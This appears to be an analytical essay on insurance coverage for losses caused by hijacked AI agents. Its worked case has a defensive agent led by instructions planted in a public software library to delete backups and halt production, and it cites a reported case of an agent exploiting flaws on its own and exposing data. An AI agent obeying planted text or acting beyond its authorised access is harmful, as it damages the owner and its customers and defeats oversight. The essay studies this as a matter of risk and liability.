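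The facts of Universal American's case are close to a hijacking. The company provided private Medicare plans, and its computers paid most medical bills without human review. Fraudsters billed it for more than $18m of care that nobody had received. Its insurance covered up to $10m in losses from a "fraudulent" entry or change of electronic data. In *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat’l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA*, Rivera (2015) wrote for New York's highest court that this clause covered unauthorised access to the computer system, but not false content that authorised users had submitted, so the insurer owed nothing.

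An insurer would compare the fraudulent bills to a prompt injection, because in both cases false material arrives by a permitted route and an automatic system acts on it. But Universal had authorised medical providers to submit bills, while the manufacturer never authorised the attacker to instruct its agent. Universal's software was also doing its normal job when it processed the false bills, whereas an injection changes the agent's goal. Rivera described the cover as applying to a "violation of the integrity of the computer system", which fairly describes a hijacking. The decision also depended on the phrase "fraudulent entry". That ruling is a serious obstacle to a claim if the policy requires only unauthorised access, but a much smaller one under Chubb's wording.

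In *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co. of America* (2016), a contractor had permission to move a pest control company's money. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the policy's phrase "fraudulently cause a transfer" required an unauthorised transfer. In the opinion, published by FindLaw, the judges reasoned that covering every transaction involving a computer and some fraud would turn a crime policy into a "General Fraud" policy.

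The insurer in the worked case would argue that the agent is like the contractor in Pestmaster. The comparison is weak, because Pestmaster's contractor was the alleged wrongdoer and Pestmaster had expressly authorised the transfers. The manufacturer gave its agent permission to delete backups but never asked it to delete all of them. The Ninth Circuit also sent the question of $11,991.89 in allegedly unauthorised transfers back to the lower court, so the contractor's general access didn't decide whether every transfer was covered. The decision isn't binding precedent either.

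An insurer might also argue that the injection was too remote from the loss. Policies often require loss to result "directly" from the covered event, and here the agent made its own decisions in between. When the oil company Apache sued its insurer, the insurer argued that its computer fraud cover was limited to hacking and similar unauthorised use (Fifth Circuit, 2016). The court ruled for the insurer because a fraudulent email was only one part of the chain of events leading to the loss, according to Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Coverage Under Computer Fraud Provision* (2017).

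Six years later, the Ninth Circuit took a view more helpful to policyholders in *Ernst & Haas Mgmt. Co. v. Hiscox* (2022), where fraudulent emails had led an employee to pay out $200,000. Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Computer Fraud and Funds Transfer Fraud Provisions May* (2022) explains that the loss still "resulted directly" from the fraud, even though the employee made the payment. The judges relied on a similar 2018 decision by another appeals court. They also rejected the idea that computer fraud cover is limited to hacking, according to *Commercial Crime Policy Covers Loss Involving Fraudulent Email*.

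If a deceived employee, who can at least pause and telephone someone, doesn't break the link between the fraud and the loss, it is hard to see why a deceived agent would. But *Ernst & Haas* helps the manufacturer only with causation. The policy in that case covered using a computer to cause a fraudulent transfer and didn't require unauthorised access, so the decision doesn't settle whether a hijacking counts as unauthorised access.

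Some policies expressly address deceived insiders. The seafood importer Aqua Star lost $713,890 after fraudulent emails persuaded it to change a supplier's bank details. Its policy excluded losses from data entered by a "natural person" with authority to use its system, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the insurer's refusal to pay, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rules Travelers Case Involving Social Engineering Fraud and Cyber* reports. An AI agent isn't a natural person, so that exclusion wouldn't cover what it enters by itself. The exclusion might apply if an employee typed or approved the damaging command. An insurer could close the gap by adding software to the exclusion.

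### Cover that needs no attacker

Some customers also buy system failure cover, which pays for an unplanned outage of their computers even if nobody attacked them. The basic AIG, Chubb and Oregon forms cover lost income only if it results from a security event, so customers would have to add system failure cover to the policy.

Southwest Airlines has spent years arguing with an insurer about such a loss. In July 2016 a computer failure disrupted its flights for three days and affected about 475,000 customers. Liberty had sold it $10m of cover for losses above $50m, but refused to pay, saying the covered losses never reached that level. A federal appeals court revived Southwest's claim in 2024. In January 2026 a Texas court held that costs the airline wouldn't have incurred "but for" the interruption are simply those it would not have had without it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas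 Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026). Southwest can also still argue that Liberty refused in bad faith, which could increase what Liberty owes.

That reading would help the manufacturer if its policy used similar words. AIG's 2013 form, for instance, also covers costs that the customer would not have incurred "but for" the interruption. But the Southwest dispute is mainly about the amount of the loss, and it doesn't establish that a hijacked agent counts as a system failure. An insurer could argue that nothing failed, because the agent worked normally and deliberately shut the machines down. The manufacturer would reply that it hadn't planned the outage, which seems the more natural reading of a policy that covers unplanned outages.

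System failure cover would be most valuable to an owner that can't prove there was an attack, because the owner would only have to show that production had stopped. The cover may have a low sublimit or exclude restoration costs. If it paid only for lost income, up to $10m, the manufacturer would still bear $29.4m after receiving the vendor's $600,000.

### What insurers said about agents in August 2026

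Insurers know that their policies don't fit AI agents well. MSIG, QBE, Beazley and others are reviewing their wording, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal based partly on interviews with eight executives at major companies. Most policies assume a particular security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack on a server, but an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it.

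The report's main example involves something very close to a defensive agent. A company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws. The agent then exploits one of the flaws on its own, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The agent's initial access may have been authorised. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance company Armilla, told Reuters that cyber policies would "absolutely" cover some losses from agents. He said the harder cases were those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use".

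A hijacking falls between those two groups because it has an attacker but may involve no stolen or misused password. It is easier to insure than the Reuters example, in which nobody acted maliciously, because the manufacturer could cite the attacker's malice under Chubb's form. The Oregon fund's phrase "in an unauthorized manner" might cover both events.

Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, said that cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognise that it is important to offer cover for such events, and Reuters found that insurers were mostly clarifying existing wording instead of adding exclusions. But QBE's position leaves open whether a hijacking is a conventional incident. Jenny Soubra of the analytics company Verisk also said that some in the industry were discussing exclusions,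 including for an agent that works as designed and makes a costly decision. Some insurers might treat that as a non-cyber event. An insurer could try to treat a hijacking the same way, though an agent following an attacker's instructions is hardly working as its buyer understood the design.

Everyone quoted has a financial interest in what buyers think of ordinary cyber policies. Armilla sells insurance for AI risks and benefits if buyers see gaps in those policies, while cyber insurers and brokers want customers to trust the policies they already have. Statements to a news agency don't bind an insurer, so an owner would do better to ask the insurer to confirm in writing that its policy covers prompt injection.

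For now, many policies neither mention nor exclude losses caused by agents. Insurers call this silent exposure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, expects insurers to be more willing to cover agents under human oversight than fully autonomous ones. *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* (Garlick, 2026) also quotes the broker Ed Ventham, who thinks most cyber policies already cover security incidents involving a business's own language models. Ventham advises companies to govern an agent "like a privileged employee", with logs, approval steps and mandatory human oversight. The logs would help with any claim, but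 the value of approval is less certain, given how often the testers in Anthropic's study missed a dangerous command. If insurers make human approval a condition of cover, owners could pay for supervision that prevents few attacks.

### What the insurer can recover from the vendor

Once the insurer has paid $25m, it can pursue the vendor through subrogation, which means taking over the manufacturer's claim with all its weaknesses, including the liability cap. The insurer never agreed to that cap, but it has no claim of its own against the vendor. If the cap holds, the insurer can recover at most $600,000, or 2.4% of what it paid.

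A case against Blackbaud, a software company that stored donor data for schools and charities, shows how such claims work. A hacker stole some of the data in 2020, and Blackbaud's clients spent money investigating the theft and notifying donors. Insurers covered 97 of those clients. Philadelphia Indemnity paid more than $600,000 and Travelers more than $1.5m, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers' Subrogation Claims* (2026). The insurers then sued Blackbaud, and a lower court dismissed their claims, partly because the insurers had not set out each client's facts separately.

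The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (Seitz, 2026). It held that the insurers could combine their claims because the clients had signed identical contracts and had similar losses from the same breach. If the same reasoning applied to agents, an insurer with 20 customers that lost money to the same injection could combine 20 claims of $600,000 into one for $12m. A lawsuit over that amount would be much easier to justify.

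The ruling leaves liability caps intact. Seitz noted that Blackbaud could still ask the court to reject any losses that its contracts capped or didn't cover. Blackbaud had also promised its clients commercially reasonable security procedures, which gave the insurers a breach of contract to allege. The insurers had lost their negligence claims in the lower court and didn't appeal them. An insurer suing a vendor that supplied its agent "as is" would have much weaker grounds for a claim.

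Insurers are also pursuing companies that provide security services. In September 2025 ACE American, part of Chubb, sued the data management company Congruity 360 and the security firm Trustwave over a ransomware attack on CoWorx, a staffing company. ACE had paid more than $500,000 under CoWorx's cyber policy. Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reports ACE's allegation that Congruity never set up multi-factor authentication, a second check on each login, even though its contract required it. A missing login check is much easier to prove than a failure to make a language model resist injection. Owners that want their insurers to have a viable claim against the vendor could negotiate similarly specific promises, such as a separate approval step before the agent deletes a backup.

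By settling with the vendor after an incident, the manufacturer can damage both the insurer's claim against the vendor and its own cover. Under the Oregon fund's form, a customer may waive claims against a vendor in a written contract before an incident, and the insurer then gives up its claim too. After an incident, the customer must do nothing to harm the insurer's rights. If the manufacturer accepted a quick $600,000 from the vendor in return for a full release, the insurer could argue that the manufacturer had breached the policy, which would put the $25m at risk.

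### Who keeps the vendor's payment

The vendor's $600,000 could go to either the manufacturer or its insurer. The manufacturer has $15m of uninsured loss: the $1m retention and $14m above the limit. Many US states follow a "made whole" rule, under which an insurer can't share in recoveries until its customer has recovered the full loss. Under that rule, the manufacturer keeps the $600,000 and bears the remaining $14.4m.

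Clear policy wording can often override the rule. The Oregon fund's form applies recoveries first to the cost of pursuing them, then to what the insurer paid, then to the retention, and last to the customer's other losses. Under that wording, the insurer would keep the whole $600,000, before counting the cost of pursuing it, and the manufacturer would bear $15m.

United Airlines and Homesite, one of its insurers, are suing each other in Chicago in a dispute over money from third parties after the CrowdStrike outage. United values its covered loss at $113.7m and had up to $200m of cover above a $50m retention. United says seven insurers paid their full limits and only Homesite refused to pay its $5m share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

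One dispute is over $20.4m that United spent on stranded passengers. United says the law required the payments, while Homesite calls them voluntary and says it never approved them. Homesite covers only losses above $95m. If the $95m includes the retention, as the amounts suggest, the loss without the passenger payments would be $93.2m and Homesite would owe nothing. After a hijacking, a manufacturer should therefore get its insurer's written consent before compensating customers.

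Homesite also accuses United of trying to recover the same losses twice. It claims that United received money from third parties for those losses and counted it towards the $50m retention, according to ch-aviation's *United Airlines sues cyber firm for 5mn over IT crash*. Homesite says the money should reduce the loss instead. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that Homesite argues in its own lawsuit that third parties have already compensated United in full.

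Suppose the hijacking cost the manufacturer $20m and the vendor paid $600,000. If that payment counts towards the $1m retention, the insurer pays $19m and the manufacturer bears $400,000. If it instead reduces the loss to $19.4m, the insurer pays $18.4m and the manufacturer bears the full $1m. With a $40m loss, the insurer owes $25m either way, because the loss is still far above the limit.

The order of repayment matters much more if a court sets aside the vendor's cap. The table includes the earlier result in which the vendor was 60% at fault and owed $24m. It leaves out legal costs and assumes that no war, AI or other exclusion applies.

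| Result | Insurer bears | Vendor bears | Manufacturer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy pays, manufacturer keeps the vendor's payment | $25m | $0.6m | $14.4m |
| Policy pays, vendor's payment goes to the insurer | $24.4m | $0.6m | $15m |
| Policy pays, cap set aside, manufacturer repaid first | $16m | $24m | $0 |
| Policy pays, cap set aside, insurer repaid first | $1m | $24m | $15m |
| Only system failure cover pays, up to $10m | $10m | $0.6m | $29.4m |
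| Policy doesn't pay | $0 | $0.6m | $39.4m |

If the insurer has first claim on any recovery, the manufacturer gains nothing from defeating the cap until the vendor has paid more than $25m. The manufacturer would then have little reason to spend years helping to prove gross negligence, even though much of the evidence would probably come from its own staff and logs.

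## NotPetya and the exclusion for state attacks

Even if a hijacking counts as a security failure under the manufacturer's cyber policy, an exclusion can remove the cover. If the attacker worked for a government, the insurer would probably cite the exclusion for war and state-backed cyber-attacks. Most current versions of this exclusion stem from the 2017 NotPetya attack and the lawsuits that followed.

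### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya was malicious software that began spreading on 27 June 2017 through M.E. Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. The attackers had broken into the developer's systems by mid-April and hidden back doors in its updates, according to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's decision in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). A server in Ukraine belonging to the drug company Merck checked for updates automatically, so it installed the attackers' code as routine maintenance.

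NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines in Merck's global network within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and more than 40,000 in the end. It spread between machines through a flaw in Windows and by using stolen passwords with ordinary administration tools. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid did not get their data back.

NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. The malware took Merck's production facilities offline and disrupted its research and sales, and Merck claimed more than $1.4bn from its insurers. The White House later blamed Russia and called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023).

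The attackers reached Merck by altering software that Merck trusted. Instructions planted in a public software library could reach a defensive agent in much the same way, and the agent's owner might not be the attacker's intended target.

### Merck v. ACE

Merck had 26 property policies with total limits of $1.75bn above a $150m deductible. These "all risks" policies covered any cause of damage they didn't exclude, and they expressly counted corrupted data as physical damage. Merck therefore didn't face the argument about unauthorised access that the manufacturer would face under a cyber policy.

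The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that the attackers very likely worked for Russia. Merck disputed this, but the courts never had to decide who was right.

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covered any action showing ill will or a desire to harm, as long as a government was behind it. On 6 December 2021 the trial court ruled for Merck. It reasoned that both sides knew cyber-attacks, some of them by states, had become more common, yet the insurers had kept virtually the same wording for years. The court concluded that Merck was entitled to assume the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

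Eight insurers, with about $699m of cover in dispute, appealed and lost on 1 May 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the appeal judges refused to stretch "hostile" to "its outer limit". They read the exclusion as requiring military action, so it didn't apply to an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to other civilian businesses, even if a government had ordered the attack.

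The history of the clause supported this reading. Insurers had introduced war exclusions for ships in the eighteenth century, and courts had applied them to losses connected with actual fighting. One court had upheld an exclusion after a military flare burned down a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War. Another had refused to apply one after armed men seized and destroyed a Pan Am airliner.

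Lawyers for insurers think the courts got this wrong. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?* criticises the trial court for reading an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare into the clause and ignoring the word "hostile". The objection has some merit, because the exclusion applied in peacetime and to any government action, not only action by the armed forces. But the insurers chose the wording and could have mentioned cyber-attacks if they had meant to exclude them.

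### What the two NotPetya cases settled

Merck's remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case, so the appeal ruling stands. It binds trial courts in New Jersey but not courts elsewhere. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) suggests that an English court might well reach a different conclusion.

In the other well-known case, the snack company Mondelez claimed more than $100m from Zurich under a property policy after NotPetya damaged its servers and laptops. Zurich cited a similar exclusion. They settled in October 2022, during the trial, so the court never ruled on the exclusion. Mondelez's policy expressly covered the "malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". That wording would help the manufacturer, since a prompt injection is an instruction even if it isn't code.

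Neither case involved a cyber policy. *Cyber War Exclusions in Focus*, by the broker Brown & Brown, says cyber underwriters did not invoke their war exclusions over those attacks. The manufacturer also can't count on a property policy to cover a cyberattack as Merck's did. The Lloyd's Market Association notes that in 2019 Lloyd's of London, the market where many specialist insurers do business, began requiring policies to address cyber risk explicitly. Many property policies now exclude it.

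*Merck* is still relevant to cyber insurance because many cyber war exclusions outside Lloyd's, according to Simmons & Simmons, remain close to a clause that predates the Second World War. An insurer using such an exclusion would have to explain why it had not changed the wording after NotPetya.

### The rewritten clauses

In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, published four model exclusions for cyber policies. The strictest, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (LMA5564), excludes every loss from a state's cyber operation. No. 2 and No. 3 (LMA5565 and LMA5566) exclude war and the most damaging state operations but leave lesser ones covered, although No. 2 limits how much the insurer pays for them. No. 4 (LMA5567) also leaves some computers outside the country under attack covered. It is the most generous of the four, but Bradley's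 *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) concludes that none is very favorable to policyholders.

Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* (2022) reported in May 2022 that insurers were slow to adopt them. That August, Lloyd's required every standalone cyber policy written there from March 2023 to exclude war, as well as state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. Each policy also had to make clear whether it covered computers outside the affected state, set out a robust way to attribute an attack to a state, and define its key terms.

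Lloyd's did not impose a particular clause, although *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) describes LMA5567 as mandatory. Some Lloyd's insurers complained that the rule put them at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere, according to *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (DAC Beachcroft, 2024).

The Lloyd's Market Association issued revised clauses in January 2023, each with an "A" version that deals with attribution and a "B" version that doesn't. The table compares the original *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* with its successor, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (LMA5567A).

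| Part of the clause | LMA5567 (November 2021) | LMA5567A (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a state | By a state or on its behalf | By a state, at its direction or under its control |
| Acts covered | Disrupting, manipulating or destroying information in another state's territory | Also copying data and degrading a computer's functions, with no mention of another state |
| Harm required outside war | Major detrimental impact on a state's functioning, through an essential service, or on its security or defence | The same |
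| Retaliation among seven named powers | Excluded if two or more suffer that level of harm | No separate rule |
| Bystanders' computers | Covered outside the affected state, except in war or retaliation | Covered outside the affected state, except in war |
| Main evidence of attribution | The view of the government where the computer is | Any objectively reasonable evidence, which may include that government's view |
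| Payment before that government attributes the attack | None while the insurer relies on a reasonable inference | No rule allowing delay |

The change from "on behalf of" to "direction" or "control" could matter a great deal, because many hacking groups support a government without taking orders from it. An insurer using the 2023 wording would have to show that the state directed or controlled the operation, not merely that it welcomed the result.

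### How much harm a state must suffer

LMA5567A gives banks, health services and utilities as examples of essential services, but it doesn't define a "major" impact. When the first clauses appeared, Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) warned that this might leave a business in one of those industries without cover just when a serious attack hit it. Simmons & Simmons considers the threshold high, since an attack can cause a country great inconvenience without stopping it from functioning. No court has decided how long the impairment would have to last.

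Most attacks on individual companies should fall well below the threshold. Rosanes applies this reasoning to an August 2026 US indictment of 17 members of an Iranian hacking group. The Department of Justice says the group broke into at least 42 companies, often for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the companies spent more than $20m on investigation and repairs. A loss of that size is serious for the victims but doesn't stop the United States from functioning.

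The threshold doesn't apply to cyber operations "carried out as part of a war", which LMA5567A excludes separately, even if they harm only one company in a distant country. War includes undeclared armed conflict between states. Because US and Israeli forces struck Iran in February 2026, an insurer could argue that an Iranian state operation against an American factory was part of a war. It would still have to prove that the operation was part of that conflict rather than ordinary espionage or theft.

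An insurer might also try to exclude an attack by Iran's unpaid sympathisers, because the clause also excludes losses arising "directly or indirectly" from war. The manufacturer could answer that the clause would not need a separate rule on cyber operations if its general rule on war already covered them.

If NotPetya was part of the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, LMA5567A would have excluded Merck's whole loss. If it was a separate operation that did major harm to Ukraine, Merck would have lost cover for its machines there. The bystander rule would have preserved cover for its machines in other countries, unless those countries had also suffered major harm.

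### The wording in use in 2025 and 2026

Lloyd's sorts clauses on state-backed cyber-attacks into types, and *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sets out the rules that still govern them. Insurers at Lloyd's can no longer write a policy without a suitable exclusion. Since January 2025 they also can't use clauses that cover wartime cyber-attacks outside the warring states, unless they sell that cover separately and explicitly.

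The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists the wording that individual insurers and brokers have submitted. Most of these clauses, including several from AIG, Beazley and Zurich, resemble LMA5567A. Chubb and AXA XL take a different approach, which Lloyd's also accepts. Their exclusion depends on whether a state responds with force, and they have a separate exclusion for broad infrastructure failures. A military response is easier to verify than a "major" impact, but this test makes the victim's cover depend partly on a government's decision.

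Three clauses from AIG and one from Zurich are more generous. They don't treat an operation as severe enough for the exclusion if it affects only the insured company. This could benefit a manufacturer whose products matter to a whole country. The association notes that Lloyd's will want to see how insurers offering this wording control the risk.

By August 2026, insurers had started covering state-backed attacks again, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* (2026). A buyer may therefore be able to get better terms than the standard ones. Latham & Watkins' *War Exclusion Developments in Cyber Insurance Policies* also advises buyers that there may be room to negotiate.

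### The argument over the exclusions

Policyholders' lawyers suspect that insurers are using the fear of war to stop covering ordinary cyber risk. Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2023) argues that not every cyber-attack related to Russia is state-sponsored or an act of war, and that the new clauses are a response to court decisions that had kept the old exclusion narrow. The second claim is probably true, but the court in *Merck* expected insurers to write new clauses if they wanted to exclude cyber-attacks.

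Premiums from many factories can pay for a few fires because a fire in Ohio doesn't make one in Germany more likely. The insurers' best argument is that state attacks are different, since a state trying to disable another country can cause thousands of claims in a day. Turk, chief underwriting officer at Lloyd's, points out that state-backed attacks may be designed to cause this kind of systemic failure.

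Turk also acknowledges that not all state-backed attacks pose a systemic risk and that some systemic risk has nothing to do with states. This weakens the case for LMA5564 and its successor, which exclude a state's attack even when it hits a single manufacturer and the insurer could easily afford to cover the loss. LMA5567A fits the insurers' argument better because it excludes attacks outside war only when they severely damage a state.

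### The worked case with a criminal and a state-backed attacker

If a criminal group working for itself plants the instructions that hijack the manufacturer's agent, none of these exclusions applies, because each requires a war or a state's involvement. If the policy otherwise covers a hijacking, the insurer pays $25m and the manufacturer bears $14.4m.

If the same instructions came from a group under a government's control, the manufacturer's share of the loss would depend on the policy's exclusion clause. The table shows that share if the vendor paid its $600,000 cap and all the affected computers were in one country. It includes the 2023 version of the strictest clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (LMA5564A).

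| Attacker and effect | Old clause, as read in *Merck* | LMA5564A | LMA5567A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group working for itself | $14.4m | $14.4m | $14.4m |
| State-backed, harms only the manufacturer | $14.4m | $39.4m | $14.4m |
| State-backed, also cripples essential services abroad | Probably $14.4m | $39.4m | $14.4m |
| State-backed, also cripples essential services at home | Probably $14.4m | $39.4m | $39.4m |
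| State-backed, part of a war | Disputed | $39.4m | $39.4m |

If an exclusion applies in full, the manufacturer bears $39.4m, even with no change in its security or choice of agent. Under LMA5564A, who bears $25m of the loss depends entirely on who wrote the planted text. If a clause like Exclusion No. 2 limited cover for lesser state attacks to $5m, the manufacturer would bear $34.4m.

The insurer's use of the exclusion might conflict with its argument about unauthorised access. LMA5567A excludes a state's "use of a computer system" to disrupt another, and defines a computer system to include software, so an agent would qualify. But if the insurer says the state used the manufacturer's agent, it comes close to admitting that an outsider used the manufacturer's computers without permission. It could avoid this by arguing that the state used only its own computer, to write and publish the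 text.

### Attribution when the owner's agent did the damage

Investigators of NotPetya could take apart the malware, examine the altered M.E. Doc updates and study the system the attackers used to send commands. Even with this evidence, the White House took nearly eight months to blame Russia, and Russia denied responsibility.

A hijacked agent may leave far less evidence of who was responsible, because the logs identify the owner's own agent as the source of the attack. The only trace of the attacker could be a paragraph of English in a public software library, and anyone could have written that paragraph or copied it from published research. The website that hosts the library may hold the best clues to the author, such as account records, and a government's intelligence on the attacker may be secret.

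An attacker's skill is also becoming weaker evidence of state involvement. *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State* (Hinton, 2026) cites Jake Bernardes, security chief at Gambit Security, as saying that AI agents now let one unskilled attacker look like a nation-state. Gambit sells security products and gains from such warnings. But if Bernardes is even partly right, an insurer can't infer much about a state's involvement from the quality of the attack.

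An attack on the medical equipment company Stryker on 11 March 2026 resembled the hijacking of a defensive AI agent because the attackers used a trusted tool against its owner. They appear to have wiped computers through Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing a company's devices, rather than with malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack*. Insurance Business' *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* counts the attack among the cases now testing the new exclusions, and cites an analysis warning that destroyed evidence complicates investigations of such attacks.

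It was easier to guess who attacked Stryker because Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems and devices. Simmons & Simmons calls a group's open allegiance to a state a useful indicator, but not proof, that the state sponsored the attack. Such groups also have reason to exaggerate. If an attacker hijacked an agent and stayed silent, the insurer would not have even a claim of responsibility as evidence.

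Doubt about the attacker's identity generally helps the manufacturer, because the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. But to be covered at all, the manufacturer may have to prove that there was an attacker. The best evidence for the manufacturer would show this without revealing which government, if any, was involved. The manufacturer can't safely stop investigating once it has that evidence, though, because policies usually require customers to cooperate with the insurer.

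The rules on attribution affect how long the manufacturer waits for its money as well as whether it gets any. Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions* predicted that attribution would cause disputes between insurers and their customers. Under the 2021 wording, an insurer that can reasonably infer that a state was responsible pays nothing while the government decides whether to attribute the attack. The 2023 wording drops that rule, but some insurers have written their own. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference if the affected state hasn't attributed the attack.

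Simmons & Simmons expects that some insurers will pay for the immediate response to an attack while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim. That would help the manufacturer pay its investigators, but the manufacturer would still have to finance $24m of lost income while it waited. A buyer could ask for a clause that requires the insurer to make interim payments until the insurer has proved that a state was responsible.

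## AI exclusions, AI-specific policies and losses that strike many firms at once

An AI exclusion could remove cover for a hijacked agent whoever the attacker was, because the agent runs on an AI model, whereas an exclusion for state attacks applies only when a government is behind the attack. Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to several kinds of policy, though mostly not to cyber policies like the manufacturer's. A few are instead selling policies written for AI. Either way, they have to consider that one flaw could let attackers hijack agents at hundreds of companies in the same week.

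### Silent exposure to AI

A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI leaves the insurer with "silent" exposure to it, as older property policies did with cyber-attacks. After the NotPetya attack, Lloyd's made insurers address cyber risk explicitly, and the law firm Fenwick sees AI insurance going through a similar change.

Claims may be harder to resolve when a policy doesn't mention AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool behind it, the product that failed, or part of the background. A hijacked agent is both the attacker's tool and the vendor's failed product, and each description puts the loss under a different policy.

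Two researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, spent much of 2026 reading the forms that insurers file with US state regulators. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them, but the largest group doesn't mention them. RAND inferred this last group by elimination, so its exact size is uncertain.

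Specialists hesitate to say which policy would pay. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the analytics company CyberCube drew a grid of six kinds of AI event against eleven types of policy, but left every square blank for insurers to fill in. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report in which the insurer AXA XL named four AI loss scenarios, including an outage at a critical AI provider, but did not say which policy each one would fall under.

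For the manufacturer, $25m depends on how a court reads a cyber policy that doesn't mention AI. The insurer has a problem too, because it has probably charged nothing for the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different companies, so they suggest, but don't prove, that underwriters are overconfident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and benefits if insurers conclude that their ordinary policies are underpriced.

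### Exclusions in general liability policies

General liability insurance pays when outsiders claim that a business injured them or damaged their property. Many US insurers build these policies from standard forms by Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional endorsements (policy amendments) that exclude generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for other kinds of liability insurance.

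| Exclusion | Insurance it changes | What it removes | Effect on a hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Can remove outsiders' claims for physical harm |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, such as libel | Little, unless the agent publishes something harmful |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Injury and property damage | Can remove claims about harm from the insured company's products |
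| PC 51380 (Berkley) | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims from any use, deployment or development of AI | Can remove the vendor's cover, or cover for the manufacturer's directors |

The three ISO endorsements define generative AI as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", including code, according to the full text in PropertyCasualty360 (2025). A defensive agent built on a language model easily fits that definition. The wording doesn't require the system to have made an error or acted without human approval.

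Each endorsement excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase as requiring only some causal connection, not proof that AI was the main cause. In the earlier example, the chain from the hijacked agent to the frozen pipes in customers' homes would probably be enough. The manufacturer could reply that the damage arose out of a crime, but harm can arise out of both AI and a crime. Its better argument may be that many courts read exclusions narrowly, as the court in *Merck* did.

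In that example, cyber policies like Chubb's exclude the $2.8m for burst pipes and injuries, so the manufacturer would claim it under its general liability policy. If that policy paid in full, the manufacturer's share of the $40m would fall from $14.4m to $11.6m. With CG 40 47 attached to that policy, neither policy would pay for the physical harm, and the manufacturer's share would stay at $14.4m.

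The three endorsements leave cyber cover in place, because each changes only the part of the policy it names and the manufacturer's cyber policy is a separate contract. General liability insurance would not have covered the $32m of lost income and restoration costs anyway, because it pays only what a company owes to others. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* says that cyber policies generally apply when an event such as ransomware or a data breach meets their terms, whether or not AI helped the attacker. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* finds the new exclusions mainly outside cyber policies. An owner should still check the endorsements on its own cyber policy, because an insurer could add a similar exclusion there.

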